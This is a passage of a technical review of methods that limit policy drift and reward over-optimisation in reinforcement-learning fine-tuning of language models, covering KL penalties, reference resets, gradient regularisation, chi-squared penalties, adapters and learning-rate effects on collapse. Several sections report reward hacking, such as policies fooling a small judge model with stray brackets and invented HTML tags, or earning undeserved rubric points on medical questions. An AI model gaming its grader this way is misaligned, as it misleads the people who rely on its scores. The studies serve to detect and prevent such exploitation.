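*ARMOR* tested whether a penalty could prevent this kind of decline. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, began to fall. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They also used that checkpoint as the reference, because penalising distance from the original base model had made performance deteriorate quickly.

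Without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. A penalty coefficient (β) of up to 0.1 only delayed the fall. At β = 1, accuracy was stable but stopped improving, and no value of β in this experiment kept it stable while letting it improve.

The paper attributes this to the reverse direction of the penalty, which left forward KL large. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the main runs put k3 in the loss, which gives a forward KL gradient at each token. Results were similar with k2, which gives a reverse KL gradient at each token, so the direction may matter less than the paper implies.

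Another weakness of both versions is that they compare the two policies only on text the current policy writes. Once the policy stops attempting a certain kind of solution, its rollouts rarely contain that solution, so the penalty has little chance to restore it.

### Can examples from the reference do better?

*ARMOR* addresses this by putting the abandoned solutions back into the training data. For each problem, it also samples answers from the reference policy and adds one correct answer to the group as an anchor. The group must also contain some wrong answers, so the anchor has a positive advantage and training makes it more probable. Raising the anchor's probability also directly reduces forward KL. The anchors must be correct because training on the reference policy's wrong answers would push the trained policy away from the reference.

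The second part of the method changes the probability ratio that PPO and GRPO clip. It replaces both the current and the old policy with mixtures that include a share 1 − α of the reference:

ratio = [α·π + (1 − α)·π_ref] / [α·π_old + (1 − α)·π_ref]

This gives the policy more room to change wherever the reference assigns high probability. If a token has a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and 0.4 under the reference, the usual 20 per cent clip limits its rise to 0.012 in one round. With α = 0.8 the limit is 0.032, so the policy can recover a forgotten token much faster. It can also move away faster from a mistake that the reference often makes.

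The researchers applied the method to the best checkpoints from DAPO and from QAE, another GRPO variant, and trained them for 200 to 240 more steps. The maths score below averages three competition benchmarks, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Starting checkpoint | Maths before (%) | Maths after (%) | GPQA before (%) | GPQA after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
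| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 | 54.3 | 49.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 39.0 |

The gains over DAPO were large, and extra training alone doesn't explain them, since the unmodified run was getting worse at that point. The policies also kept their variety. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct rose for both DAPO models and was unchanged for QAE. The gain over QAE was smaller and came with a slight loss of general ability. The paper suggests this is partly because QAE ignores about 80 per cent of the samples in each batch, and those samples can include the anchors.

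The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which inflates the results on that benchmark. Both DAPO models improved by between 3 and 9 points on the other two maths benchmarks, which the researchers did not use to choose checkpoints.

Tests of each part alone suggest that the anchors keep training stable. With only the mixed ratio, accuracy on AIME24 rose from about 37 to above 40 per cent and then fell again. With only the anchors, training was stable, but accuracy levelled off lower than with both. The full method also reversed the decline in a run that had already deteriorated, though it did better when it started from the best checkpoint.

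Anchors require extra computation because the reference has to generate answers too. They also depend on the verifier to identify which of those answers are correct. With a learned reward model, a high-scoring answer from the reference could be an exploit, and adding it to every group would train the policy to repeat it.

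## Do other regularisers work better than a fixed penalty?

Several other regularisers have worked better than a fixed KL penalty in small experiments. The evidence is strongest for resetting the reference policy and penalising steep gradients, because one research group compared both with a tuned KL penalty. The evidence for the other methods comes mostly from theory or from comparisons with an untuned penalty.

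### Reference resets

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using a KL penalty with β = 0.0001. Towards the end of the first stage, training became unstable and validation scores fell. When NVIDIA continued the run unchanged, the score on a set of programming-contest problems dropped sharply.

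They responded with a hard reset, which copies a recent version of the policy into the reference and clears the optimiser's stored information about past gradients. Training then continued with the same settings, and validation scores rose again. They reset again later, mainly when scores fell or stopped improving. The final model beat the starting one by about 15 points in maths and 14 in coding, though later stages also changed the training data, the reward and the maximum response length.

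Liu and colleagues explain that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy's updates shrink. Resetting the reference policy to the current policy brings the penalty's gradient back to zero, so it no longer cancels the reward's gradient.

It is less clear that this happened at such a small β. Liu and colleagues put the k3 estimator in the loss, which gives each sampled token a weight of β·(π_ref/π − 1), while the reward term gives it a weight equal to its advantage, often around 1. To match an advantage of 1, the reference would have to give the token about 10,000 times the probability that the policy does. Advantages partly cancel across a batch, so the penalty may matter more than this suggests. But clearing the optimiser may have helped just as much, and they did not test the two changes separately.

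### Does a reset just weaken the penalty?

Each training period tilts the policy that the previous one produced, so k periods with a reset of the reference model between them have the same optimum as one run with a coefficient of β/k, if each period converges. Resetting might therefore be an indirect way to weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for each method. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the proxy's training data and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's own.

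| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed KL penalty | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Keeping the original reference and using β/i in the i-th period gives the same sequence of optima as the resets. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets. In another comparison, resets and a weak fixed penalty reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

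Methods with the same optimum can approach it differently. Suppose training has converged in each of the first four periods. If the schedule then lowers the coefficient from β/4 to β/5, the penalty still cancels four-fifths of the reward gradient, whereas a reset removes the penalty's gradient completely. This difference can explain faster learning with resets, but not a higher gold reward at the same proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that each reset keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model has become more accurate. Within each period, the reward model's errors on the policy's own outputs shrank after the reward had levelled off.

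Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a moving reference seriously harmed image generation. The results may differ because of how closely the reference follows the policy. Ackermann and colleagues left 200 steps between resets and used a β of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.03 to 0.1 for the fixed penalty. Longer gaps generally gave more gold reward at a given KL, but needed more training. Resets do not limit total drift, so a developer who uses them needs another way to decide when to stop.

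Resets changed DPO's win rates by less than 2 points in either direction. The researchers speculate that resets had little effect because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could learn to avoid.

### Gradient regularisation

A reward model's mistakes can form narrow peaks, where one odd way of formatting an answer earns a high score and nearly identical answers do not. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, such a large difference in score must be partly wrong. Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound:

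excess loss ≥ 2·[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]²·P

The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences between the policy's answers than the true reward would. P is the probability that two sampled answers lie within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. L is the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with distance, and σ is the logistic function. The bound holds only if K is larger than Lδ. With K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the excess loss is at least 0.22·P, so if a policy often produces such pairs, the proxy must be inaccurate in the region the policy samples from.

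A proxy can also be wrong in a flat region. The length-rewarding proxy described earlier has no sharp peak, but a policy can still exploit it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their argument also relies on a link between flatness in the parameters and flatness in the outputs, which they prove only for Gaussian policies over continuous actions. That setting fits some robot policies better than language models, but all their experiments used language models.

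Their method subtracts γ·‖∇J‖² from the objective, where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the regulariser. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but it grows faster around a sharp one, and noisy updates keep moving the policy around the top. The exact gradient of this new term requires second derivatives, so the algorithm estimates it by calculating the ordinary gradient twice:

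g₁ = gradient of the loss at the current parameters φ

g₂ = gradient of the loss at φ + ε·g₁

update direction = −[g₁ + γ·(g₂ − g₁)/ε]

The step ε·g₁ leads to slightly worse parameters. If the surface curves little there, g₂ is close to g₁ and the correction is small. In the maths experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so the bracket reduces to g₂ and the policy follows the gradient measured at the slightly worse parameters. Both gradients use the same rollouts, so computing the second adds little time. An update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

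For general instruction following, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

| Qwen2.5 policy | No regulariser | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
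| 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including training new reward models. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate reward model, resets did best, at 42.4 per cent against 40.2 for gradient regularisation.

Gradient regularisation brought the largest gains on grade-school maths when a small language model served as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but policies trained without a regulariser still got it to accept wrong answers by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. Without a regulariser, the true accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9. It reached 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 with gradient regularisation. When a program checked the answers instead, accuracy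 was 72.9 per cent without a regulariser, 72.4 with the KL penalty and 75.7 with gradient regularisation.

The researchers did not tune β or γ for these maths experiments, so a better β might have narrowed the gap. In the unregularised runs with a judge, the gradient norm rose as the exploitation began. A rising gradient norm is therefore a possible warning sign, although an exploit in a flat region would not cause one.

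### Pessimism about the reward

Developers can also lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. The early method was to train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose three models score an ordinary good answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and score an exploit 0.3, 0.5 and 4.0. The exploit has a higher average than the good answer (1.6 against 1.0) but a lower minimum (0.3 against 0.9), so training a policy on the minimum favours the good answer.

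*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that cautious optimisation against an ensemble of reward models practically eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-n, and did the same with PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but didn't end it, because the models in an ensemble often made the same mistakes. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose models differed only in their fine-tuning.

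Newer work builds the pessimism into the divergence penalty, so that one reward model is enough. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, but chi-squared averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½·(average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over outputs y sampled from π, minus 1)

This makes a large difference for rare outputs. The earlier policy produced a bizarre, overrated response once in a thousand answers and gained 1,000 points of proxy reward for only 0.02 nats of KL. Its chi-squared divergence is about 500,000, so at β = 0.04 the penalty is 20,000 points. The best policy under that penalty gives the bizarre response about once in 40,000 answers, while the best policy under a KL penalty with the same β gives it almost every time.

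Chi-squared also measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The reward model learns from the reference's responses, so its typical error on them can be small. If s is the root-mean-square error there, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error under another policy:

average error under π ≤ s·√(1 + 2χ²)

A chi-squared penalty therefore charges the policy for moving to where the reward model may be unreliable.

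The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. With rewards between 0 and R and a penalty coefficient β, the optimal policy can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

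Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four possible answers, two of which are so rare that the preference data may contain neither. The reward model then cannot tell which of the two is excellent and which is worthless, and it may guess wrong. Here is one version of their example:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
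| Excellent but rare | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Worthless but rare | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The reference policy earns a true reward of 0.30. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the worthless answer 94 per cent of the time and earns 0.03, while the optimal policy under the combined penalty gives it 26 per cent of the time and earns 0.36. The gap is small when each method uses its own best β: KL earns about 0.34 and the combined penalty about 0.37. The main advantage of the combined penalty in this example is that a badly chosen β does much less harm. The gap at the best β widens as the two uncertain answers become rarer.

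Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the preference data covers well, while the amount of data DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy it could choose. The guarantee for χPO includes a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the ideal β depends on quantities that a developer can't observe.

Long responses pose a practical difficulty because the probability ratio applies to the whole response. A limit of 11 on the ratio allows a KL of at most log 11, or 2.4 nats, however many tokens the response has. If learning a task requires 10 nats, β would have to be thousands of times smaller. The ratio also multiplies across tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 20 per cent more likely, the log-ratio is 36 but the ratio is about 7 × 10¹⁵, so a few samples could easily dominate any estimate of the penalty.

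*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested chi-squared penalties in simulated environments with rewards that policies were known to exploit. It applied them to the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. Two policies can choose similar actions in each state and still visit very different states overall. In every environment, regularising the occupancy measure gave more true reward than regularising the action probabilities. Chi-squared was also less sensitive to its coefficient than KL and often reached a higher true reward.

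### Do low-rank adapters limit drift?

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which save memory by freezing each weight matrix W and training a correction BA. B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r is the rank. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, ask whether this restriction can replace the KL penalty. For a network with one layer and k inputs, they derive the approximate bound

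KL ≤ μ·e^μ, with μ = √(r·k)·(‖B₀‖·‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖·‖ΔB‖)

A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices, and ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training. The bound rises with the rank r, but the factor √r comes from a loose step in the proof. It disappears if the proof directly uses the fact that a matrix M, whatever its rank, can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of ‖M‖. Rank then affects the bound only through the sizes of the matrices. It restricts the directions in which the weights can move but not how far, so even a rank-1 change can transform a policy if it is large enough.

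The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Rottman and colleagues trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school maths. KL rose with rank in all three families, and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Adding a KL penalty barely changed accuracy, and leaving it out shortened training by about 5 to 11 per cent on average.

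They also compared rank-16 adapters with full fine-tuning on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. The adapters kept KL about ten times lower. Under full fine-tuning, the reward collapsed to zero without a penalty and ended at 3.0 with β = 0.05. With adapters, it ended just below 4.0 with or without the penalty.

The runs lasted 300 steps and used a single random seed. All used the same learning rate, although adapters usually need a higher one than full fine-tuning, so part of the stability may come from the policy changing more slowly rather than from low rank. The result concerns collapse, and the researchers did not test whether adapters stop a policy from exploiting a flawed reward.

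### Penalties that vary by sample

A fixed β penalises good and bad outputs at the same rate. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, replace it with

β_sample = β₀ − A

where A is the sample's advantage. Their method, ADRPO, penalises divergence less on outputs that score above average and more on those that score below. For language models they set β₀ to 0.04 and clip A to between −0.04 and 0.04, so the coefficient ranges from 0 to 0.08. GRPO's advantages are usually much larger than that, like the +1.73 and −0.58 in the earlier robot example. In practice the rule works almost like a switch, which removes the penalty from above-average answers and doubles it for the rest.

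On questions about audio, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.0 per cent accuracy with ADRPO, compared with 74.2 for GRPO with a fixed β of 0.04 and 68.6 before training. Halving or doubling the clipping range changed the result by at most 0.3 points. With two small text models, ADRPO earned much more reward than GRPO, about five times as much in one case. But Fan and colleagues scored the text with the same reward model they used for training, so the higher reward doesn't show that the answers were better. They did not tune GRPO's fixed β for either comparison.

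The image results are stronger evidence of real improvement. Fan and colleagues used ADRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3 to produce images that match their prompts, as scored by the CLIP model, and then judged the images with other measures. The score from ImageReward, the learned model of human preferences, rose from 0.97 to 1.61, while diversity stayed about the same. An earlier method with a fixed penalty reached 1.22 and lost about a quarter of the diversity. However, ADRPO also changed the main training loss to push the model away from poor images, which may account for part of the difference.

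ADRPO is a risky defence against over-optimisation because it calculates the advantage from the proxy reward. An answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model scores well above average and so gets little or no penalty, while a legitimate answer that the reward model scores too low gets double the penalty. The rule is safer with an accurate verifier, where a high advantage usually means a better answer.

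## How does the learning rate affect drift and collapse?

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the policy's parameters. Lowering it slows drift and can prevent or merely postpone collapse, but it doesn't correct a flawed reward. How low the rate must be depends on how stale the rollouts are and on whether anything pulls the policy back towards the reference.

### Does over-optimisation cause collapse?

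Experiments that change either the reward or the training settings show that each failure can occur without the other.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to answer medical questions. Each question came with a checklist, and a language model gave points for the items an answer satisfied. When GPT-4o-mini did the grading, the training reward rose until the end of the run, but the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Training didn't break down, but the policy earned more and more points it didn't deserve. Among newly credited checklist items, the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent.

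Another run used a more accurate grader, with the learning rate and all other settings unchanged. The share of wrongly credited items stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, and the HealthBench score improved until the end. Reward quality therefore determined whether the policy over-optimised.

By contrast, Song and colleagues used the same right-or-wrong verifier in all their runs, and whether a run collapsed depended on the staleness and the learning rate. Exploitation of the verifier can't directly explain these collapses, because it raises the training reward, whereas in a collapse that reward falls.

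A high learning rate can do similar damage in ordinary GRPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on grade-school maths for 80 steps. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, accuracy ended at 52.6 per cent. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it reached 47.8 per cent by step 30 and then fell to 37.2 per cent. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, it ended at 45.4 per cent and was still rising. Tripling the rate from 10⁻⁵ therefore lowered final accuracy more than cutting it to about a third.

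In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) also separate the two failures. They trace instability in a 30-billion-parameter model to distorted weights on individual tokens in the training objective, rather than to an exploitable verifier. The distortion comes partly from numerical mismatch between the sampling and training software. They accept that exploitation can also destabilise training. The two failures still need different fixes, because a better reward model won't stabilise a run whose updates are faulty, and lowering the learning rate doesn't improve a reward model's accuracy.

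### How do stale rollouts bias the gradient?

In asynchronous training, some processors generate rollouts while others update the policy. The system copies the new weights to the generating processors every S updates. The generating policy matches the trained policy just after each copy, then falls up to S − 1 updates behind before the next one. Asynchronous training saves time because the processors don't have to wait for the longest answer in a batch, but it computes the gradient from answers that the current policy might not have generated.

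PPO and GRPO use the probability ratio ρ to correct for stale rollouts, which were generated by an older policy. Song and colleagues show that a ratio for the whole response would fully remove the bias if the advantages were fixed and there were no clipping. The usual token-level ratio leaves some bias because it doesn't correct for changes in the probability of the earlier tokens. Suppose an answer can begin with method A or method B. The old policy chose each half the time, but the current one chooses B only 10 per cent of the time. Half of the later tokens in the stale rollouts still follow B, so the gradient gives them five times the weight they should have.

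*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the token-level objective as a first-order approximation, which is reliable only while the two policies are close.

GRPO's advantages are also stale, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the old policy's rewards. Suppose the success rate on a hard question has risen from 10 to 20 per cent since the policy generated the rollouts. With a large group of answers, the old standard deviation is 0.3 and the current one is 0.4, so the update is a third too large and pushes the policy further in the direction it was already moving. If the success rate on an easy question has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, the update is a quarter too small. Clipping also changes the gradient, mostly by removing updates that would push the policy further in the direction it has already moved.

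Staleness can therefore speed the policy up or slow it down. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the bias is at most proportional to the distance between the current and stale parameters. That distance is at most proportional to the lag multiplied by the learning rate η, so a lag of 32 updates at a low learning rate can do less harm than a lag of 8 at a high one.

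Other experiments confirm that staleness harms training. *BAPO* (2025) found that as staleness increased, GRPO became less stable and clipped more tokens, and entropy fell faster. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), GRPO, DAPO and GSPO all had lower average accuracy after 1,600 gradient steps when each batch of rollouts was used for 16 updates rather than 4.

Stale rollouts still contain useful information. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) restored fast early learning by widening the clip range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5. It traces collapse to tokens that have negative advantages and that the policy has already made much less likely. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead adapts the clip range to how stale the rollouts are, because a fixed range became more fragile as the lag grew.

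### When does asynchronous training collapse?

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition-maths problems. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems. They kept the usual clip of 0.2 and a small KL penalty (β = 0.001), and held the learning rate constant within each run. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

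| Updates between copies (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on Sη, the product of the interval between weight copies and the learning rate. Every run with Sη of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run with Sη of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/S. If learning speed is roughly proportional to the learning rate, a system that copies weights a quarter as often needs about four times as many updates to learn as much, which could cancel the time saved by copying less often.

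The exponent is uncertain because the runs only give a range for the largest stable learning rate at each S. Extra runs with the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 were stable at 8 × 10⁻⁸, so the limit there is between 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. At S = 8 it is between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. Quadrupling S therefore lowers the largest stable rate by a factor of between 2 and about 6, which is consistent with the factor of 4 predicted by the proposed law.

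Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was proportional to 1/η and did not depend on S. The cumulative learning rate at collapse (the number of updates multiplied by η) was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in all nine collapsing runs for each model. This perfect agreement is partly due to coarse measurement, because a collapse becomes visible only when the generating processors receive new weights. With S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶, the first new copy had already failed, so the policy could have broken at any point in the first 32 updates. Any single cumulative learning rate between about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would therefore fit all nine runs as the point of collapse.

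The timing of collapse doesn't seem to be due to chance. When Song and colleagues repeated the four S = 32 runs of the larger Llama model, collapse occurred at the same copy for all three random seeds.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of maths problems. It collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher rates, which gives a budget of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, twice that of the Llama models. At 10⁻⁷ it remained stable for about 800 updates. This supports the 1/η law for a second model family, but because S was always 16, these runs don't test whether the budget is independent of S for Qwen3-8B. The larger budget could also come from the different data.

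A lower learning rate can make an unstable run look safe. At S = 32, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. A developer who stopped at update 300 would have seen no failure and might have used the same settings for a longer run. At the slightly lower rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the larger Llama model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. By then it had used three and a half times the collapse budget, so the budget applies only to runs above the stability limit.

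This suggests that a developer can estimate the budget from a few short runs at high rates, divide it by the rate they want to use, and make sure that the test run lasts well beyond that number of updates. Getting a warning of collapse during the run is harder. Song and colleagues tracked the cosine between successive gradients, which is near 1 when they point the same way. In the run that collapsed at update 320, the cosine fell to about 0.05, much as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

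### Why would there be a fixed budget?

Song and colleagues explain both laws with a feedback loop. When the policy moves, it leaves behind the copy that generates the rollouts, and the resulting bias may push it further in the same direction. Let s measure how consistently the updates share a direction, from 0 (no common direction) to 1. From one copy to the next, the model says that

s_next = Φ(γ·s), with γ proportional to η·(S − 1)/2

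Here γ is the strength of the bias relative to the noise in the gradient, and (S − 1)/2 is the average lag. The function Φ rises with its input and levels off at 1. For example, if Φ(x) = x/√(1 + x²) and γ = 0.5, a slight common direction of s = 0.1 shrinks to 0.05, then 0.025, and dies out. If γ = 2, it grows to 0.20, 0.37 and 0.59 and settles at 0.87. The change from shrinking to growing happens at γ = 1, which corresponds to a nearly fixed value of Sη.

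The learning-rate budget comes from the optimiser. Song and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so a stronger gradient doesn't produce a much larger step. Once s is close to 1, the parameters therefore move a nearly constant distance v per unit of learning rate. If training collapses at a fixed distance R from the start, it does so when the cumulative learning rate reaches R/v. Staleness determines whether the policy enters this steady movement but has little effect on v.

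Below the threshold, updates in the model can behave more like a random walk. The distance then grows with η times the square root of the number of updates, so the number of updates needed to reach R is proportional to 1/η². This would explain how stable runs could outlast the budget.

Song and colleagues prove only the limit on the size of the bias from general conditions. For the rest of the model, they assume that the bias reinforces recent movement, that the common direction survives each copy (when the bias briefly returns to zero), and that failure occurs at a fixed distance. They acknowledge that these are separate assumptions and list experiments that could test them, such as comparing stale and fresh gradients at the same policy.

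The simple Φ above also fits the results poorly. The run with S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷ was at most 25 per cent above the threshold, where s would settle at 0.6 or less under this Φ. It should have needed at least 1.5 times the cumulative learning rate of the run with S = 8 and η = 10⁻⁶, but the recorded times allow a ratio of at most about 1.3. A Φ that makes s jump almost to 1 at the threshold would fit better. Song and colleagues show that such functions exist but don't derive one from GRPO. The two laws are therefore useful summaries of the experiments, but the mechanism behind them is still a hypothesis.

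### Can a low learning rate replace the KL penalty?

The learning rate also affects drift in runs that never collapse. Over N updates, the steady part of KL grows like N² and the random part grows like N, and both are roughly proportional to η². Halving the rate therefore cuts the KL after N updates to about a quarter. But if the developer then doubles the number of updates to learn as much, the steady part returns to its original value and the random part rises to half of its original value. When most of the drift is steady, a lower rate mostly makes training take longer to reach a similar policy.

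Sabbaghi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate in supervised fine-tuning made KL divergence from the starting model rise faster. They expect that a lower rate would reach the same level with more steps.

Drift at a given learning rate can also depend on the optimiser. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), AdamW moved 1.2-billion-parameter models further from their initial policy than the newer optimiser Muon did at the same rate.

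Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, provide evidence on whether a low rate is enough by itself. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. Some runs had the usual KL penalty with β = 0.05. Others replaced it with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied:

reward = r(y) − (β/|y|)·log π(y)

Dividing by the length |y| stops the policy from getting a larger bonus just by writing more. The entropy runs used β values from 0.01 to 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries. The table lists initial learning rates, which decreased over time in every run.

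| Model | KL penalty, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus, 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable | Not tested |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable | Over-optimised | Over-optimised | Over-optimised |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable | Not tested |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved on its starting point with an entropy bonus, but it did about as well without the bonus, so the low learning rate kept it stable. With an entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty.

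With a well-tuned penalty, KL from the reference rose at first and then grew slowly. With an entropy bonus, it kept growing, roughly linearly in the smallest and largest models. Those two models remained stable during the single pass through the data, whereas the 2.8-billion-parameter model was badly over-optimised at similar KL values. Nothing was slowing the growth of KL in the stable runs, so they might have over-optimised with longer training.

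The step-to-step KL stayed bounded with the KL penalty, even in runs where a weaker penalty eventually led to over-optimisation. With the entropy bonus, it kept increasing despite the lower learning rates. Çağatan and Akgün tightened the clip from 0.2 to 0.0001 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the steps still grew and the policy still over-optimised.

An entropy bonus can't pull the policy back towards the reference because it doesn't depend on the reference. Ignoring the length adjustment, its optimum is proportional to exp(r/β), whereas the optimum with a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). If every response earned the same reward, the KL penalty would keep the policy at the reference, but the entropy bonus would push it towards random text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random text has an entropy of 10.8 nats per token, so at β = 0.5 the bonus would be 5.4 points.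 As the policy drifts towards text that the reference would rarely generate, the KL penalty grows, but the entropy bonus may also grow, which would reward the drift.

The entropy bonus rose in the over-optimised runs and fell in the stable ones. To test whether it was part of the cause, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, which penalised varied output. This kept the smallest model stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.05 or 0.1, and its summaries were about as good as those trained with a KL penalty. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no coefficient they tried gave a stable improvement. The bonus therefore contributed to the failure in the smallest model, but removing or reversing it isn't a general solution.

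Each setting had only one random seed, so the surprising instability of the middle-sized model, the least stable of all, could be chance. The KL penalty was also tested at only one learning rate, so it is unknown how much better its runs could have been or at what rate they would have failed. The contrast between the two kinds of run is large and consistent enough to believe for this task, but it may not hold for reasoning models, whose answers are much longer than these summaries of at most 53 tokens.

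SimPO, which trains directly on comparisons, also needed a low learning rate. It resembles DPO but has no reference policy, and Çağatan and Akgün show that it corresponds to the entropy-bonus objective with two practical additions. On the smallest Pythia model, SimPO over-optimised at a rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, and did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### Does the learning rate decide how much a model forgets?

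The learning rate accounts for part of the difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* trained Qwen2.5-VL to classify small photographs. GRPO caused little forgetting across the learning rates and training lengths tested. With supervised fine-tuning, high learning rates improved accuracy on the photographs but caused catastrophic forgetting in other domains.

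The study also looked for damage inside Qwen2-VL after training it on spatial reasoning. The researchers took out the vision encoder (the part that processes images) and retrained it. Even then, the encoder from the supervised model did worse than the original, while the one from the GRPO model about matched it. Some of the harm from supervised training may therefore lie in how the model represents images, not only in how it answers.

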